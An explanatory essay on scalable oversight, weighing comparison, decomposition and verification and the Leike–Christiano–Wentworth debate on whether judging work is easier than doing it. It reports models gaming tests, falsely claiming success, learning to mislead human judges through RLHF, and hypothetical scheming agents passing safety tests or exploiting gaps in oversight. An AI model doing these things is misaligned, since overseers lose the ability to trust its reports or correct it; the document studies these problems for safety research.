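# Comparison, decomposition and verification as ways for weak models to oversee stronger ones

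## What it means to oversee an output one cannot grade

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as, roughly, the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of what a task requires. The supervisor can be a person or another model, and is a weak overseer whenever the supervised model is more capable at the task. Machine learning developed mostly in the opposite situation, where the people who labelled the data knew the right answers and the model was trained to match them.

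Overseers have to judge a model's outputs both during training and after release. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, people rate sample outputs or pick the better of two. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those verdicts, and training then pushes the main model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. After release, somebody still has to decide whether to merge the model's code or act on its diagnosis. At both stages, people observe quality only through the opinion of a judge, which here means an overseer giving a verdict.

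When the judge cannot tell a good output from one that only looks good, training rewards both. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect on programming problems. A pilot had shown that people who judge programs rely on a few simple tests they write themselves, so the researchers based a small coding model's reward on only the two easiest tests for each problem. Ten engineering and computer science students then judged programs from before and after this training. They had ten minutes for each program and could run the code. Approval rose by 14.3 percentage points while correctness barely changed. On problems that both versions got wrong, the students accepted 29.6% of the earlier programs and 47.9% of the later ones. They spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so the errors did not come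 from less effort. The later programs were harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test a student thought of, whereas wrong programs from before the training typically failed the first. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the resulting models misled people far less often, which points to the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning itself as the cause.

That model had 7 billion parameters, tiny by the standards of 2026, and its judges were students. The mechanism doesn't obviously depend on either fact. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out that if training selects for approval, the errors that remain will be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. They also cite figures from the developers of more recent models. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the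 tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. They add that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, but they expect that to change as the tasks get harder to check.

### Easier questions about the same program

Suppose a bank asks a model to replace its payment software and gets back 200,000 lines of code that seem to work. The engineer responsible for the code is a good programmer, but could not have written it and would need months to read it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) uses a similar example, a million lines of very complicated code, and says people could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user intended, whether the model answers questions about it honestly, or whether it is safe to run.

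Grading the software would mean giving it an absolute score, or a verdict of right or wrong, without comparing it to anything. Judges grade better when they have a reference answer, meaning one known to be correct. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), eleven open models scored outputs from 1 to 5. On average, they gave the output people preferred a higher score 67.8% of the time without a reference and 73.6% with one. The bank has no reference answer, and would not need the model if it did.

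In *comparison*, the model writes the software twice, and the engineer says which version is better without scoring either. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) defines this formally as a function that takes an instruction and two responses and returns the label of one of them. The engineer no longer needs a scale, or any idea of how good payment software could be, but still needs a sense of which differences matter. If one version has tidier code and the other handles a payment that fails halfway, a judge who notices only the tidiness will choose wrongly. The verdict also doesn't reveal a flaw that both versions share, because one of them wins anyway. This is why *RealMath-Eval* (2026) associates pairwise ranking with collecting preferences, and scoring one output at a time with uses that need a calibrated absolute judgment, such as marking a student's solution.

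*Decomposition* splits the one hard judgment into many smaller ones, which the overseer makes separately and then combines. The engineer, or several engineers, might check whether each function does what its description says. Nobody has to keep all 200,000 lines in mind, but somebody has to know that the pieces cover the whole and how to combine the small verdicts. This is easy for a long mathematical proof, which is valid if every step follows from earlier ones and the last step is the theorem. It is harder for software, where a rounding rule can be correct in one module but lose money because of how another module uses the result. Bowkis and colleagues raise two further difficulties. Some pieces will still require judgments on which experts disagree, and if the small verdicts share a mistaken assumption, treating them as independent makes the combined verdict overconfident. They still think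 decomposition is useful wherever each piece is easier to judge than the whole.

*Verification* means checking a proposed answer instead of producing one. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a site like Instagram, which takes a team years to write, though anyone can quickly see whether it works. The bank's engineer could run last year's payments through the new software and see whether the balances agree. A program such as Lean can mechanically check every step of a proof once someone has written it in Lean's formal language. The overseer then doesn't need to know how the answer was produced.

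The overseer must still know what the check establishes, which is difficult. One proposal for reducing the work of code review is to have the model write assertions, short statements of what must be true of a function's result, for people to read instead of the code. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, describe a function that should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some threshold. The model's assertion checked only for a close pair of unequal numbers. It looks plausible, but it raises an error when the only close pair is the same number twice, and it checks nothing when the function reports no close pair. In their experiment, 86 Python programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, the latter about chance, and felt equally confident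 about both. Plain-English explanations did not improve their performance overall.

Formal proof moves the difficulty from checking the program to checking the specification, because a program that provably meets a wrong specification is still wrong. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited a benchmark in which models write programs in Lean and prove that the programs meet a specification. People had written the 161 reference specifications carefully, but the audit found 80 of them arguably wrong. The team that built the benchmark reviewed each finding and accepted all of them.

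An overseer may always need some knowledge of the subject. In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), judge models assessed other models' answers more accurately on questions the judges could answer themselves. This may be partly because easy questions are also easy to judge.

### What the verdict is for

How good a judge has to be depends on what happens after the verdict. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review* (2026), six AI reviewers gave plain yes-or-no verdicts on programs. They wrongly rejected 10.6% of the correct programs and wrongly accepted 1.0% of the faulty ones.

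If the bank is choosing among finished outputs, the reviewers' 10.6% chance of rejecting a correct one hardly matters. If five of ten drafts are correct and errors are independent, the reviewers would reject all five about once in 75,000 tries. A judge who scores every draft too low by the same amount also picks the same draft, because the ranking doesn't change.

If the bank is *deciding whether to trust* the one program it has, a wrong rejection means a rewrite, while a wrong acceptance may lose customers their money. The 1.0% is also less reassuring than it looks, because the share of accepted programs that are faulty depends on how many were correct to begin with. When half of the programs that reach the reviewers are correct, about one in ninety of those they accept is faulty. When only one in ten is correct, the figure rises to one in eleven, even though the reviewers are just as accurate.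 Models fail most on hard tasks, so an acceptance is least reliable where the bank would like to rely on it. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) examines a rule under which a committee of judges accepts code only if every member agrees. Requiring unanimity reduces wrong acceptances, provided the judges do not all miss the same things, but it increases wrong rejections.

*Training* is different because the model adapts to the judge. Scattered errors slow learning and largely cancel out, but the model learns a consistent error. Suppose the 1.0% is all one kind of fault, such as programs that misplace payments only on the last day of the year. Someone picking from ten drafts will seldom see it, but a training run of a million programs will produce it thousands of times, and the judge will reward it each time. The error rate also stops being fixed for a given judge, as the students' rise from 29.6%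 to 47.9% showed. Wrong rejections do harm too, because they teach the model to avoid correct solutions that look strange.

These methods are still mostly experimental. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such an oversight protocol in production.

### Small models in place of people

If nobody can grade an output, nobody can tell whether the overseer judged it correctly. Researchers therefore test oversight methods on tasks whose answers they already know, and deliberately limit what the overseer knows.

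Bowman and colleagues tried sandwiching, a design Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 for models whose ability lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts evaluate the results only at the end. For a first trial, Bowman and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, with the answer key in place of the experts. People who could chat with an unreliable assistant beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. The design requires participants to be less able than the model, but on each of the two tasks, one of five participants did better unaided than the model and was left out. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same design to software, where a user who cannot fully specify or check a program tries to steer a strong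 model and an expert rates the result.

People are slow and expensive, so most experiments use a small model in place of the non-expert and a larger one in place of the future system. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, took nine sets of questions and reduced each question to one right and one wrong answer. A stronger model, Gemini Pro 1.5, argued for an answer, a weaker judge such as GPT-3.5 or Gemma 7B chose one, and the researchers checked the choice against the answer key. The main comparison is with the same judge answering alone. On some tasks they widened the gap between the models by hiding from the judge an article that the stronger model could read. The study took about five million model calls, too many for any panel of people to match.

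A small model is a poor stand-in for a person in several ways. Its mistakes come largely from lack of ability, while people also get tired and defer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) suggests that even highly trained judges may assume a model is competent, reasoning that nobody would pay them to evaluate it otherwise, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people who supervise AI systems tend to trust them more than is warranted. Burns and colleagues worry that human errors may be easier for a future model to imitate than small models' errors are for today's large models, because the future model will have a detailed picture of how people behave. They also suspect that the tests are too easy, because the large model was already trained on a great deal of human work at the level the tests ask for. Solutions that are clear to a small model may also not be clear to a person.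 *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) mainly studied whether smaller models could follow a solution, and concedes that legibility to humans is what ultimately matters. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their study did not include human judges, superhuman models, or any training on the judge's verdicts.

The known answers are sometimes wrong. Correcting the labels in the code-review study lowered the measured rate of wrong rejections from 10.6% to 3.7%, so the reviewers had often been right where the answer key was wrong. A deeper worry is that tasks with an answer key tend to be what Bowkis and colleagues call crisp, with clear criteria for success, while the judgments that most need help are fuzzy, such as what a set of experiments implies about a model's safety. In a LessWrong post, Ansh defends such tests by arguing that a field is not necessarily easier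 just because people can check its results. Cryptography, for example, may be as hard as AI safety but have had more work put into it, so success there would be informative. Ansh concedes that a model with hidden aims could probably recognise the test domain and behave well in it. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing on finished research too recent for the model to have seen, which would at least include fuzzy questions with known outcomes.

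Researchers disagree about how far the easier questions can take a weak overseer. Jan Leike, in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, holds that judging work is in general easier than doing it. Sceptics answer that checking is often as hard as doing, especially when there has been pressure to hide flaws. Burns and colleagues hope instead that strong models can learn from weak supervisors without copying their mistakes (weak-to-strong generalization). Who is right depends on whether comparing is really easier than grading, whether hard judgments can be split into easy ones, and how much harder it is to find an answer than to recognise one. It also depends on whether weaker critics or staged debates improve the overseer's verdicts, and whether those verdicts stay accurate once a model has been trained to win them.

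## The case that judging work is easier than doing it

Jan Leike led OpenAI's alignment team when he published *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* in December 2022. It defends a plan in which AI systems do most alignment research and people check the results. The plan saves effort only if checking research is easier than doing it. Leike believes it is, and considers this one case of a very general principle that "evaluation is easier than generation".

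Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had put it more strongly that June. Eliezer Yudkowsky had listed reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, and seemed to think people couldn't verify alignment research that an AI proposed. Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that this didn't fit practical experience in research and development, where verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He didn't argue the point at length, and said it was not part of his central hopes for alignment. In a comment on another post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he traced the intuition to everyday experience. For example, reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it.

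### Football, smartphones and peer review

Most of Leike's examples are just as ordinary. Football fans can tell who is winning and who is playing well, though hardly any of them could play at that level. Leike thinks any sport worth watching must be like this, because most of the audience has to be able to judge the play while the best players still stand out. Shoppers can say which of two smartphones they prefer, including which is nicer to hold, without knowing how to build one. Employers spend much less effort judging work than employees spend doing it. If those judgments were uninformative, promotions and firings would be roughly random, and companies that put no effort into judging work would be outcompeting the rest.

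Leike also gives nutritional supplements as a counterexample. Buyers would need a laboratory to check whether a pill contains what the label lists, and low-quality products often flood the market. Evaluation seems easier for phone buyers and sports fans because they can use the phone or see the final score. Leike concedes that nobody knows how much easier evaluation remains without such real-world feedback.

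Leike's most detailed example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference that once had two committees judge the same papers independently. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews of three hours each take 12 hours in total. The committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, and he puts agreement on acceptance at 94% for papers rated good enough for a talk. Leike finds this agreement remarkable given that writing took about a hundred times as much effort as reviewing, though people usually cite the experiment to show how noisy peer review is.

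The 77% is less impressive than it sounds, because committees that reject most papers will often agree by chance. If each accepted a random quarter of the submissions, they would agree 62.5% of the time. At that acceptance rate, 77% agreement means each committee would reject nearly half of the papers the other accepted. Leike also calls the agreement much higher than the 70–80% he reports between the people who labelled data for OpenAI, but that is true only of the 94% figure. Still, the reviewers clearly agreed more often than chance would predict, and reviewing took about 1% of the time the work itself did.

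Two committees can agree and still be wrong, though, because they may overlook the same problems. The reviewers were also the authors' peers, so their 12 hours show that someone of equal ability can judge work quickly, but not yet that a weak overseer can.

Leike thinks these points suggest that the principle holds for alignment research, but he doesn't claim they prove it. He also argues that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to do, a person who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else, and every company building advanced AI would have to find the solution for itself. The difficulty would therefore affect human research too. That seems right as far as it goes, but human authors seldom try to deceive their readers, and an AI model might.

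### What P versus NP says about checking and finding

Computer science can make the claim exact for formal problems. Wei gives the example of sudoku, where solving a puzzle means trying many candidates, while checking a filled-in grid is trivial. The standard textbook case is satisfiability, which asks whether some combination of true and false values for a logical formula's variables makes the whole formula true. A formula with 100 variables has 2<sup>100</sup> combinations, about 10<sup>30</sup>, but a computer can confirm that a given combination works by reading through the formula once. Evidence that can be checked this way is called a certificate.

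NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. P is the class of questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. Every question in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the certificate and work out the answer itself. In this sense, checking is never harder than finding. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, though nobody has proved it. If they are, for satisfiability and many other problems, certificates are quick to check but no polynomial-time method always finds the answer.

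This statement is about the hardest cases as problems grow, so it doesn't give the size of the gap for any particular task. It also covers only questions whose answers have short certificates. If no combination makes the formula true, there is in general no known short way to prove that. A count of the combinations that work is probably even harder to check. Overseers often face claims without short certificates. An input that makes a program fail is a certificate that the program has a bug. But the bank's engineer would most like to check that the program has no bugs, and that claim usually has no certificate unless someone writes a formal proof.

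Other questions fall outside the theory because nobody can state them precisely. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), the sceptic John Wentworth gives the example of buying a fridge. He wants the one that is best by his own long-term values, but couldn't write down a test that only the best fridge would pass. A commenter replied that this doesn't make the question hard in the sense used in complexity theory. If Wentworth could write a formula for scoring fridges, he could score them all; since he can't, the theory doesn't show whether the question is easy or hard. The question of whether a piece of alignment research is good seems similarly difficult to state precisely. P versus NP shows that a large gap between checking and finding is possible, but it is only an analogy for most of the work Leike has in mind.

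### Using the gap more than once

Christiano's answer to the problem of missing certificates is that, although it may be extremely hard to tell whether code has a security hole, it is usually easy to confirm one that someone has pointed out. So a second model can search for flaws. If it reports that a line charges customers twice when a payment is retried, the engineer can check the line and try the input. If a capable model searches and finds nothing, that is at least some evidence that the code has no such flaws.

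Recursive reward modelling builds a training method on this idea. It keeps the basic set-up of RLHF, but gives the people who judge the outputs AI assistants to help them, and trains the assistants in the same way. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, describes it as a series of levels:

1. Level one consists of tasks that people can judge reliably by themselves. Ordinary RLHF is enough here. Reporting bugs belongs on this level if a person can confirm each report.
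2. Level two consists of tasks that people can judge only with an assistant trained on level one, such as writing a whole code base.
3. Level three needs an assistant trained on level two, and so on. Some bugs, for instance, only show up in a complicated test, and then somebody has to check the test for bugs as well.

Suppose the engineer and an assistant are together about as capable as the model they supervise. If judging work were as hard as doing it, they could just about supervise that model, but nothing stronger. If judging is easier, they can supervise a model slightly stronger than themselves, which can then help them supervise the next one. According to Leike, splitting a hard judgment into easy ones relies much less on judging being easier than doing.

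In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (December 2023), he guesses how much of an advantage easier evaluation provides. He measures capability by the computing power used in pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wants to align models up to about 10,000 times beyond human level on that scale, which might take two or three rounds of recursion. He expects easier evaluation to supply a factor of 10 to 100, and a simple form of weak-to-strong generalization perhaps another 10. Assisted oversight or some other technique would have to cover the rest.

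The 10,000 is an educated guess, as he says, but he has one measurement of the margin. The people who labelled data for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, could judge answers at a level corresponding to roughly 100 to 1,000 times more pretraining compute than the answers they could write. But those were requests sent to an early commercial model, and the margin for research could be quite different.

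At each step, the overseer must be able to judge the assistant's work, either alone or with help from the level below, and the levels can't depend on each other in a circle. The assistant also has to find nearly all the flaws that matter, because a person can confirm the bugs it reports but not that it has reported them all. And the overseer has to know when to trust the assistant, which Leike calls a core open problem. A model may understand better than its trainers which level a task belongs to. It could then notice that a task is too hard for its oversight and act without constraint. Leike said in 2023 that he didn't know how to deal with this.

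In the 2022 essay, Leike proposes limiting the damage by discarding any work that people can't rigorously evaluate, even if it is good. Suppose a model predicts the effects of drugs very accurately but can't explain how. Even with AI assistance, people couldn't tell whether a drug it designed was safe, and trials might miss side effects that take years to appear. Recursive reward modelling wouldn't work well in this case, so people would have to do without the drug or find another way to test it. Leike thinks alignment research can accept this kind of loss, because a system that only does research for its developers doesn't have to compete with less careful products.

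### The exceptions Leike grants

*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* lists several tasks for which the principle fails. Signing one's name is easier than telling whether a squiggle is one's signature. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it is very hard to tell whether a string of bits is an encrypted picture of a dog. These two examples may not matter much for oversight. Cryptography also has examples where the principle holds. An audience member at the 2023 talk pointed out that a digital signature is very hard to produce without the secret key, but anyone can verify it.

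Outputs designed to fool the judge are a more serious exception. Programs that play Go far better than any person still lose to simple tricks. Leike also describes a way to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the attacker can trigger later, by controlling only the random numbers used in a model's training. A reviewer who had never heard of this would see nothing wrong in the training code. Leike thinks such outputs might still be easier to judge than to produce, but doesn't claim to know.

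If the bank suspected that its new software contained something malicious, the engineer would have to review it by reading alone, because running it could trigger the attack. Leike says it could then be easier to rewrite the code from scratch than to find the hidden flaw. He mentions Rice's theorem, by which no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. An overseer can still reject any program that is hard to follow. But one would expect hidden flaws and code too risky to run from a model that can't be trusted, which is when oversight matters most.

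### How the view has changed since 2022

The argument hardly changed for some time. In 2023 Leike told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that evaluation is easier "for a lot of tasks that we care about, including alignment research". After leaving OpenAI, Leike (2024) repeated the claim in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and also reported an experiment. People judged whether model-written programs were correct without running them or writing tests, and some had help from a model trained to point out bugs. Those with help did better on average, but the difference was small enough that it could have been noise. Leike called the verdict a "resounding 'maybe'" and hoped that a stronger critic would settle it. In 2022 he had been encouraged by an earlier study in which critiques helped people find 50% more flaws, though the task wasn't hard for people to begin with.

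By January 2026 Leike was at Anthropic, and in *Alignment is not solved* he describes himself as more optimistic about alignment than ever. Much of his optimism now comes from other evidence, mainly how well fairly simple training has removed bad behaviour from recent models. The essay relies on the claim that researchers will be able to read and understand the work of a human-level AI researcher because it is their own field. This is narrower than the general principle that judging work is easier than doing it, which the essay doesn't repeat. Leike writes that once models act in ways people no longer understand, improving them would be like optimising against a test that one can't look at and doesn't fully trust, and he calls this problem unsolved.

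Leike also reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although his team spent much of its oversight research in 2025 on them. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks they have labels for don't benefit from reasoning, so their methods had nothing to improve. This is a problem for the original argument, because he has written on X that most alignment research is "not very crisp" and takes research taste to evaluate. He proposes starting with the parts where progress is measurable. For the rest, models could try many ideas, filter the findings and replicate the interesting ones. *Can we safely automate alignment research* makes a similar argument and is most hopeful about work that people can check through experiments or formal methods.

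Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this is enough. They argue that people's judgment of fuzzy research is systematically flawed, so even models that don't intend sabotage could produce a convincing but badly wrong case that a system is safe. One of them, Jacob Pfau, commented under *Alignment is not solved* that every part of a research project involves fuzzy decisions, including what to plot and which results to flag, and that closely related models will tend to make the same mistakes. Leike replied that most of these decisions probably don't matter much, and that people will keep evaluating the important results for a while. But he agreed that getting better work out of models on fuzzy tasks is one of the plan's weakest points.

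## The case that checking is often as hard as doing

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks that people who believe checking is easier than doing have looked at the wrong sample of problems. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he notes that they often take the idea from P versus NP. But a problem belongs to NP only if its solutions are easy to check, so they can't extend the conclusion to problems whose solutions are hard to check.

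### Programs that halt

Wentworth's counterexample is the halting problem. A program halts if it eventually stops instead of running forever. Writing one that halts is trivial, since a single line that prints a word will do, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts. If a perfect checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and does the opposite of the prediction. The program would loop forever if the checker returned "halts" and stop if it returned "runs forever". The checker would be wrong about this program either way, so a perfect checker can't exist.

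The person who writes a program chooses which one to write, while the checker has to check whatever program they are given. As one commenter put it under Wentworth's later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a producer can stay within the part of a subject they understand well. If the bank's engineer wrote the payment software, they would use only techniques they know, but the model's 200,000 lines may use techniques they don't. Wentworth thinks this matters most when there is an adversary, which can be implicit, such as any process that favours outputs the checker gets wrong. Turing's program is an extreme case because its author designs it to defeat a specific checker.

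The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the writer needs only one program that halts, while the checker must handle all programs. Another commenter pointed out that the writer's matching task would be to produce every program that halts, which is also impossible. The same commenter suggested a better example. Anyone can multiply two large primes, but it is much harder to tell from a large number alone whether it is the product of two primes. But whoever made the number knows the primes and could share them, which would make checking easy again. Both examples are therefore about outputs given without the reasons behind them.

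### Goods whose flaws the buyer never looks for

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth uses shopping as his example instead. He expects that if he thoroughly researched a random item in his house, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, he would find flaws that make his life worse and that he would have paid to avoid. He didn't notice them in the shop because he didn't know what to look for, so the manufacturer had no reason to fix them. One of his examples is a desk that holds the screen at an awkward height. He bends his neck without noticing, his neck hurts hours later, and he has to put in some effort to work out why.

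Unlike the halting problem, the height of a screen takes seconds to check, but the buyer never thinks to check it. Wentworth expects the same problem when people delegate alignment research to AI. They don't know what to look for, so he expects the work to have important flaws that nobody notices.

Seeing the outcome doesn't always help with checking either. Wentworth imagines a company where 100 workers each build one part of an expensive product that works only if every part does. When the product fails at launch, the worker who made one of the connectors still can't tell whether that connector was at fault, and finding out would be a large project of its own.

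It is hard to say how common such hidden flaws are. Wentworth says his view is very testable, but that testing it would take a lot of work because somebody would have to research many different products in depth. One commenter reported instead that learning more about popular products mostly revealed good features they had overlooked.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected that Wentworth was attacking the claim that checking is easy, when Shah and Christiano claim only that it is easier than doing. A badly designed refrigerator is evidence against this only if the buyer could more easily build a better one. Shah seems right about this, since someone who doesn't know that screen height matters would also build a bad desk.

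The claim Shah defends is about saving effort, but an overseer also needs to know whether to trust the result. That depends on how good the check is, not on how much effort it saves. Wentworth argues that if people's survival depends on even one property of an AI system that is hard to verify, they can't safely outsource that system's alignment, even if they can easily check everything else. His candidates for such a property include whether the system is strategically deceiving people, whether it builds another AI, and whether its idea of a "human" extends to new situations the way ours does.

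Christiano asks much less of checking. Under the earlier post, Wentworth had argued that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers are allowed to miss things, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to review if missing a problem carried a death sentence. Christiano replied that nobody would be competent to write papers either if errors in them carried a death sentence. He agreed that investigators don't catch most fraud with high probability, but said that delegating work to AI requires only a "meaningful probability of being caught". That may well be enough for work that people can redo after a failure, but it is harder to accept for a decision to release a system that could do irreversible harm.

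### Sending back whatever is unclear

Christiano also answered the halting example. Someone who orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall might get one of 6.0000001 inches. Confirming its height would take very precise instruments and a view on what "tall" means for sand, but the buyer can just ask for a taller pile. Similarly, someone who orders a program that halts might receive one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic and stops when it finds one. Checking that it halts would mean settling whether arithmetic is inconsistent, but the buyer can send it back and ask for another.

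This is compatible with Turing's proof, because the checker no longer has to decide every case. A comment on *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible* describes a checker with three possible verdicts on a program: secure, insecure for a stated reason, or uncertain, in which case the programmer has to improve it. A very crude checker for halting would accept only programs without loops or recursion (functions that call themselves). It would never wrongly accept a program, but it would reject most useful software. Better checkers accept more, particularly if the programmer has to supply a proof.

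*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, makes a related point about a paper that applied such impossibility results to AI. The paper's argument doesn't show that nobody can design complex AI systems without unintended consequences, although popular summaries took it that way. If that were so, the established field of formal verification would be undermined too.

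Rejecting unclear work means losing some good work. It also works only if the overseer can tell what is unclear. A commenter under the later post distinguished outputs that a reviewer is unsure about, and can ask to have explained, from outputs that a reviewer feels sure about while overlooking something. The commenter expected the second, dangerous kind to be rare with a good reviewer. Kaufman and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this. The programmers they tested felt as confident about incorrect assertions as about correct ones, so they wouldn't have known which to send back. Christiano accepts that someone could hide a subtle trick in a program whose behaviour looks obvious, but replies that somebody else could then point it out.

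### Flaws that someone else points out

This answer, like Leike's proposed bug-finding assistants, relies on flaws being easier to confirm than to find. Christiano thinks checking is hard almost entirely because an attacker can put all their effort into one hiding place, while a defender has to search everywhere.

Christiano challenged Wentworth to produce software with a vulnerability that is really hard to confirm even after someone has pointed it out. He had looked at entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that does something malicious, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly when shown where to look.

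Wentworth disagreed, saying that even if such counterexamples were common, people would still mostly fail to notice them, because it would be hard to verify that they were counterexamples. He also thinks jury trials, which he considers notoriously unreliable, suggest that a lawyer can point out a real problem in the other side's case without ordinary people being able to confirm it. Another commenter replied that juries might be unreliable for other reasons, such as courts explaining the criteria badly or jurors ignoring them.

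Christiano had the stronger argument in this exchange, at least for software. Researchers can look for flaws that take one hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm and measure how common each kind is, without having to find one that nobody could ever confirm. If an engineer can't follow a report of a vulnerability, the person who reported it can prove it exists by carrying out the attack. Objections to research often can't be proved this way. If a critic objects that an experiment on honesty doesn't really measure honesty, rerunning the experiment won't settle the question, and experts may disagree about the objection as much as they did about the experiment.

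Another commenter on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* objected that being able to easily confirm the problems a critic reports doesn't show that it has reported them all. People can fix one reported problem after another and still have no good reason to believe the AI when it reports that everything is fine. Christiano had already left the discussion by then.

Suppose the bank's software has 20 flaws, and a critic finds each one with 90% probability, independently of the others. Even if the engineer checks every report correctly, there is an 88% chance that at least one flaw remains. A second, equally good critic whose misses are independent of the first's would reduce this to 18%, but a copy of the first critic that misses the same flaws would leave it at 88%. Fixing one flaw can also make another worse. The commenter's example was a medical test, which can easily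 avoid all false positives or all false negatives, but not both.

The difficulty is familiar in security. Schneier (2016), in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, observes that people can easily point out weaknesses in airport security but can't demonstrate that a precaution is unnecessary. He thinks they can still estimate and compare how cost-effective different precautions are. An overseer could do something similar by planting known flaws and counting how many the critic finds, though real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones.

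### Where human judgment is systematically wrong

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute imagine AI agents doing more and more of the research on whether the next generation of agents is safe. This research ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming, that is, not covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the probability is high enough, people deploy that agent and it helps to assess its own successor. They worry that the estimate could be badly wrong even if none of the agents doing the research is scheming.

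They take the distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks from Leike, and add that a fuzzy task can still be easy to supervise. For example, hardly anyone could define exactly what makes something a picture of a bus, but people recognise buses very well. Human judgment is systematically flawed on what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. Asking more experts doesn't help much, because experts tend to be wrong in the same direction.

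Their historical example is the luminiferous aether. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed, despite a lack of evidence, that light travelled through this medium, and they gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Physicists could correct the mistake because they could keep testing and revising their ideas. Bowkis and colleagues think this works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. They think alignment can't rely on it at all, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

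People who try to make a model more capable can usually train it, run a benchmark, make a change and try again. Alignment researchers can't put a powerful model in a position to cause a catastrophe to see what it does. They have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply. Even work that looks well defined requires such judgments. For example, an agent that searches for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what it finds.

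Besides the errors that survive training for approval, Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to make some mistakes that no human researcher would. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. This is easy to fix, but a reviewer may never think to look for it. Agents can also produce more research than people have time to review, and some of it may rest on concepts that people can't follow. If agents also begin to choose the measures of success, a flaw in one measure will affect all the research that optimizes for it.

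How often this will happen is uncertain. Bowkis and colleagues report no experiment of their own. They cite errors by current models, such as convincing but false proofs, but these are necessarily errors that somebody caught. They also accept that human research has undetected errors.

### Ten studies with one assumption in common

Even if every study is correct, people can combine them wrongly. Suppose a new model has a 50% chance of being a schemer, and researchers run ten tests. A safe model always passes, while a scheming one passes each test half the time. If the tests are independent, a scheming model passes all ten only once in 1,024 tries, so after ten passes the probability of scheming is about 0.1%.

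Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten tests rest on the same false theory of how models behave, and that a scheming model would then pass every one. After ten passes, the probability of scheming is about 9%, more than ninety times as high as before. Passing another thousand tests based on the same theory would barely lower it. Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example without the numbers. They also mention other sources of shared error, such as agents with the same weights and training data, and human reviewers with the same biases.

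Splitting the assessment into smaller questions doesn't by itself solve this. Unlike a step in a proof, each piece of a safety assessment yields only a probability, and the overseer has to know how likely the pieces are to be wrong together. A person who checks ten studies one at a time can judge each one correctly and never notice that they all rely on the same theory.

Comparing the studies in pairs may not be enough either, because Bowkis and colleagues note that groups can depend on each other even when no two members do. For example, suppose someone tosses two fair coins and records how each one landed and whether they matched. Any two of these facts are independent, but together they determine the third. Ten studies form only 45 pairs but 1,013 groups of two or more. The dependencies can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every study that had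 ruled this out would become unreliable at once.

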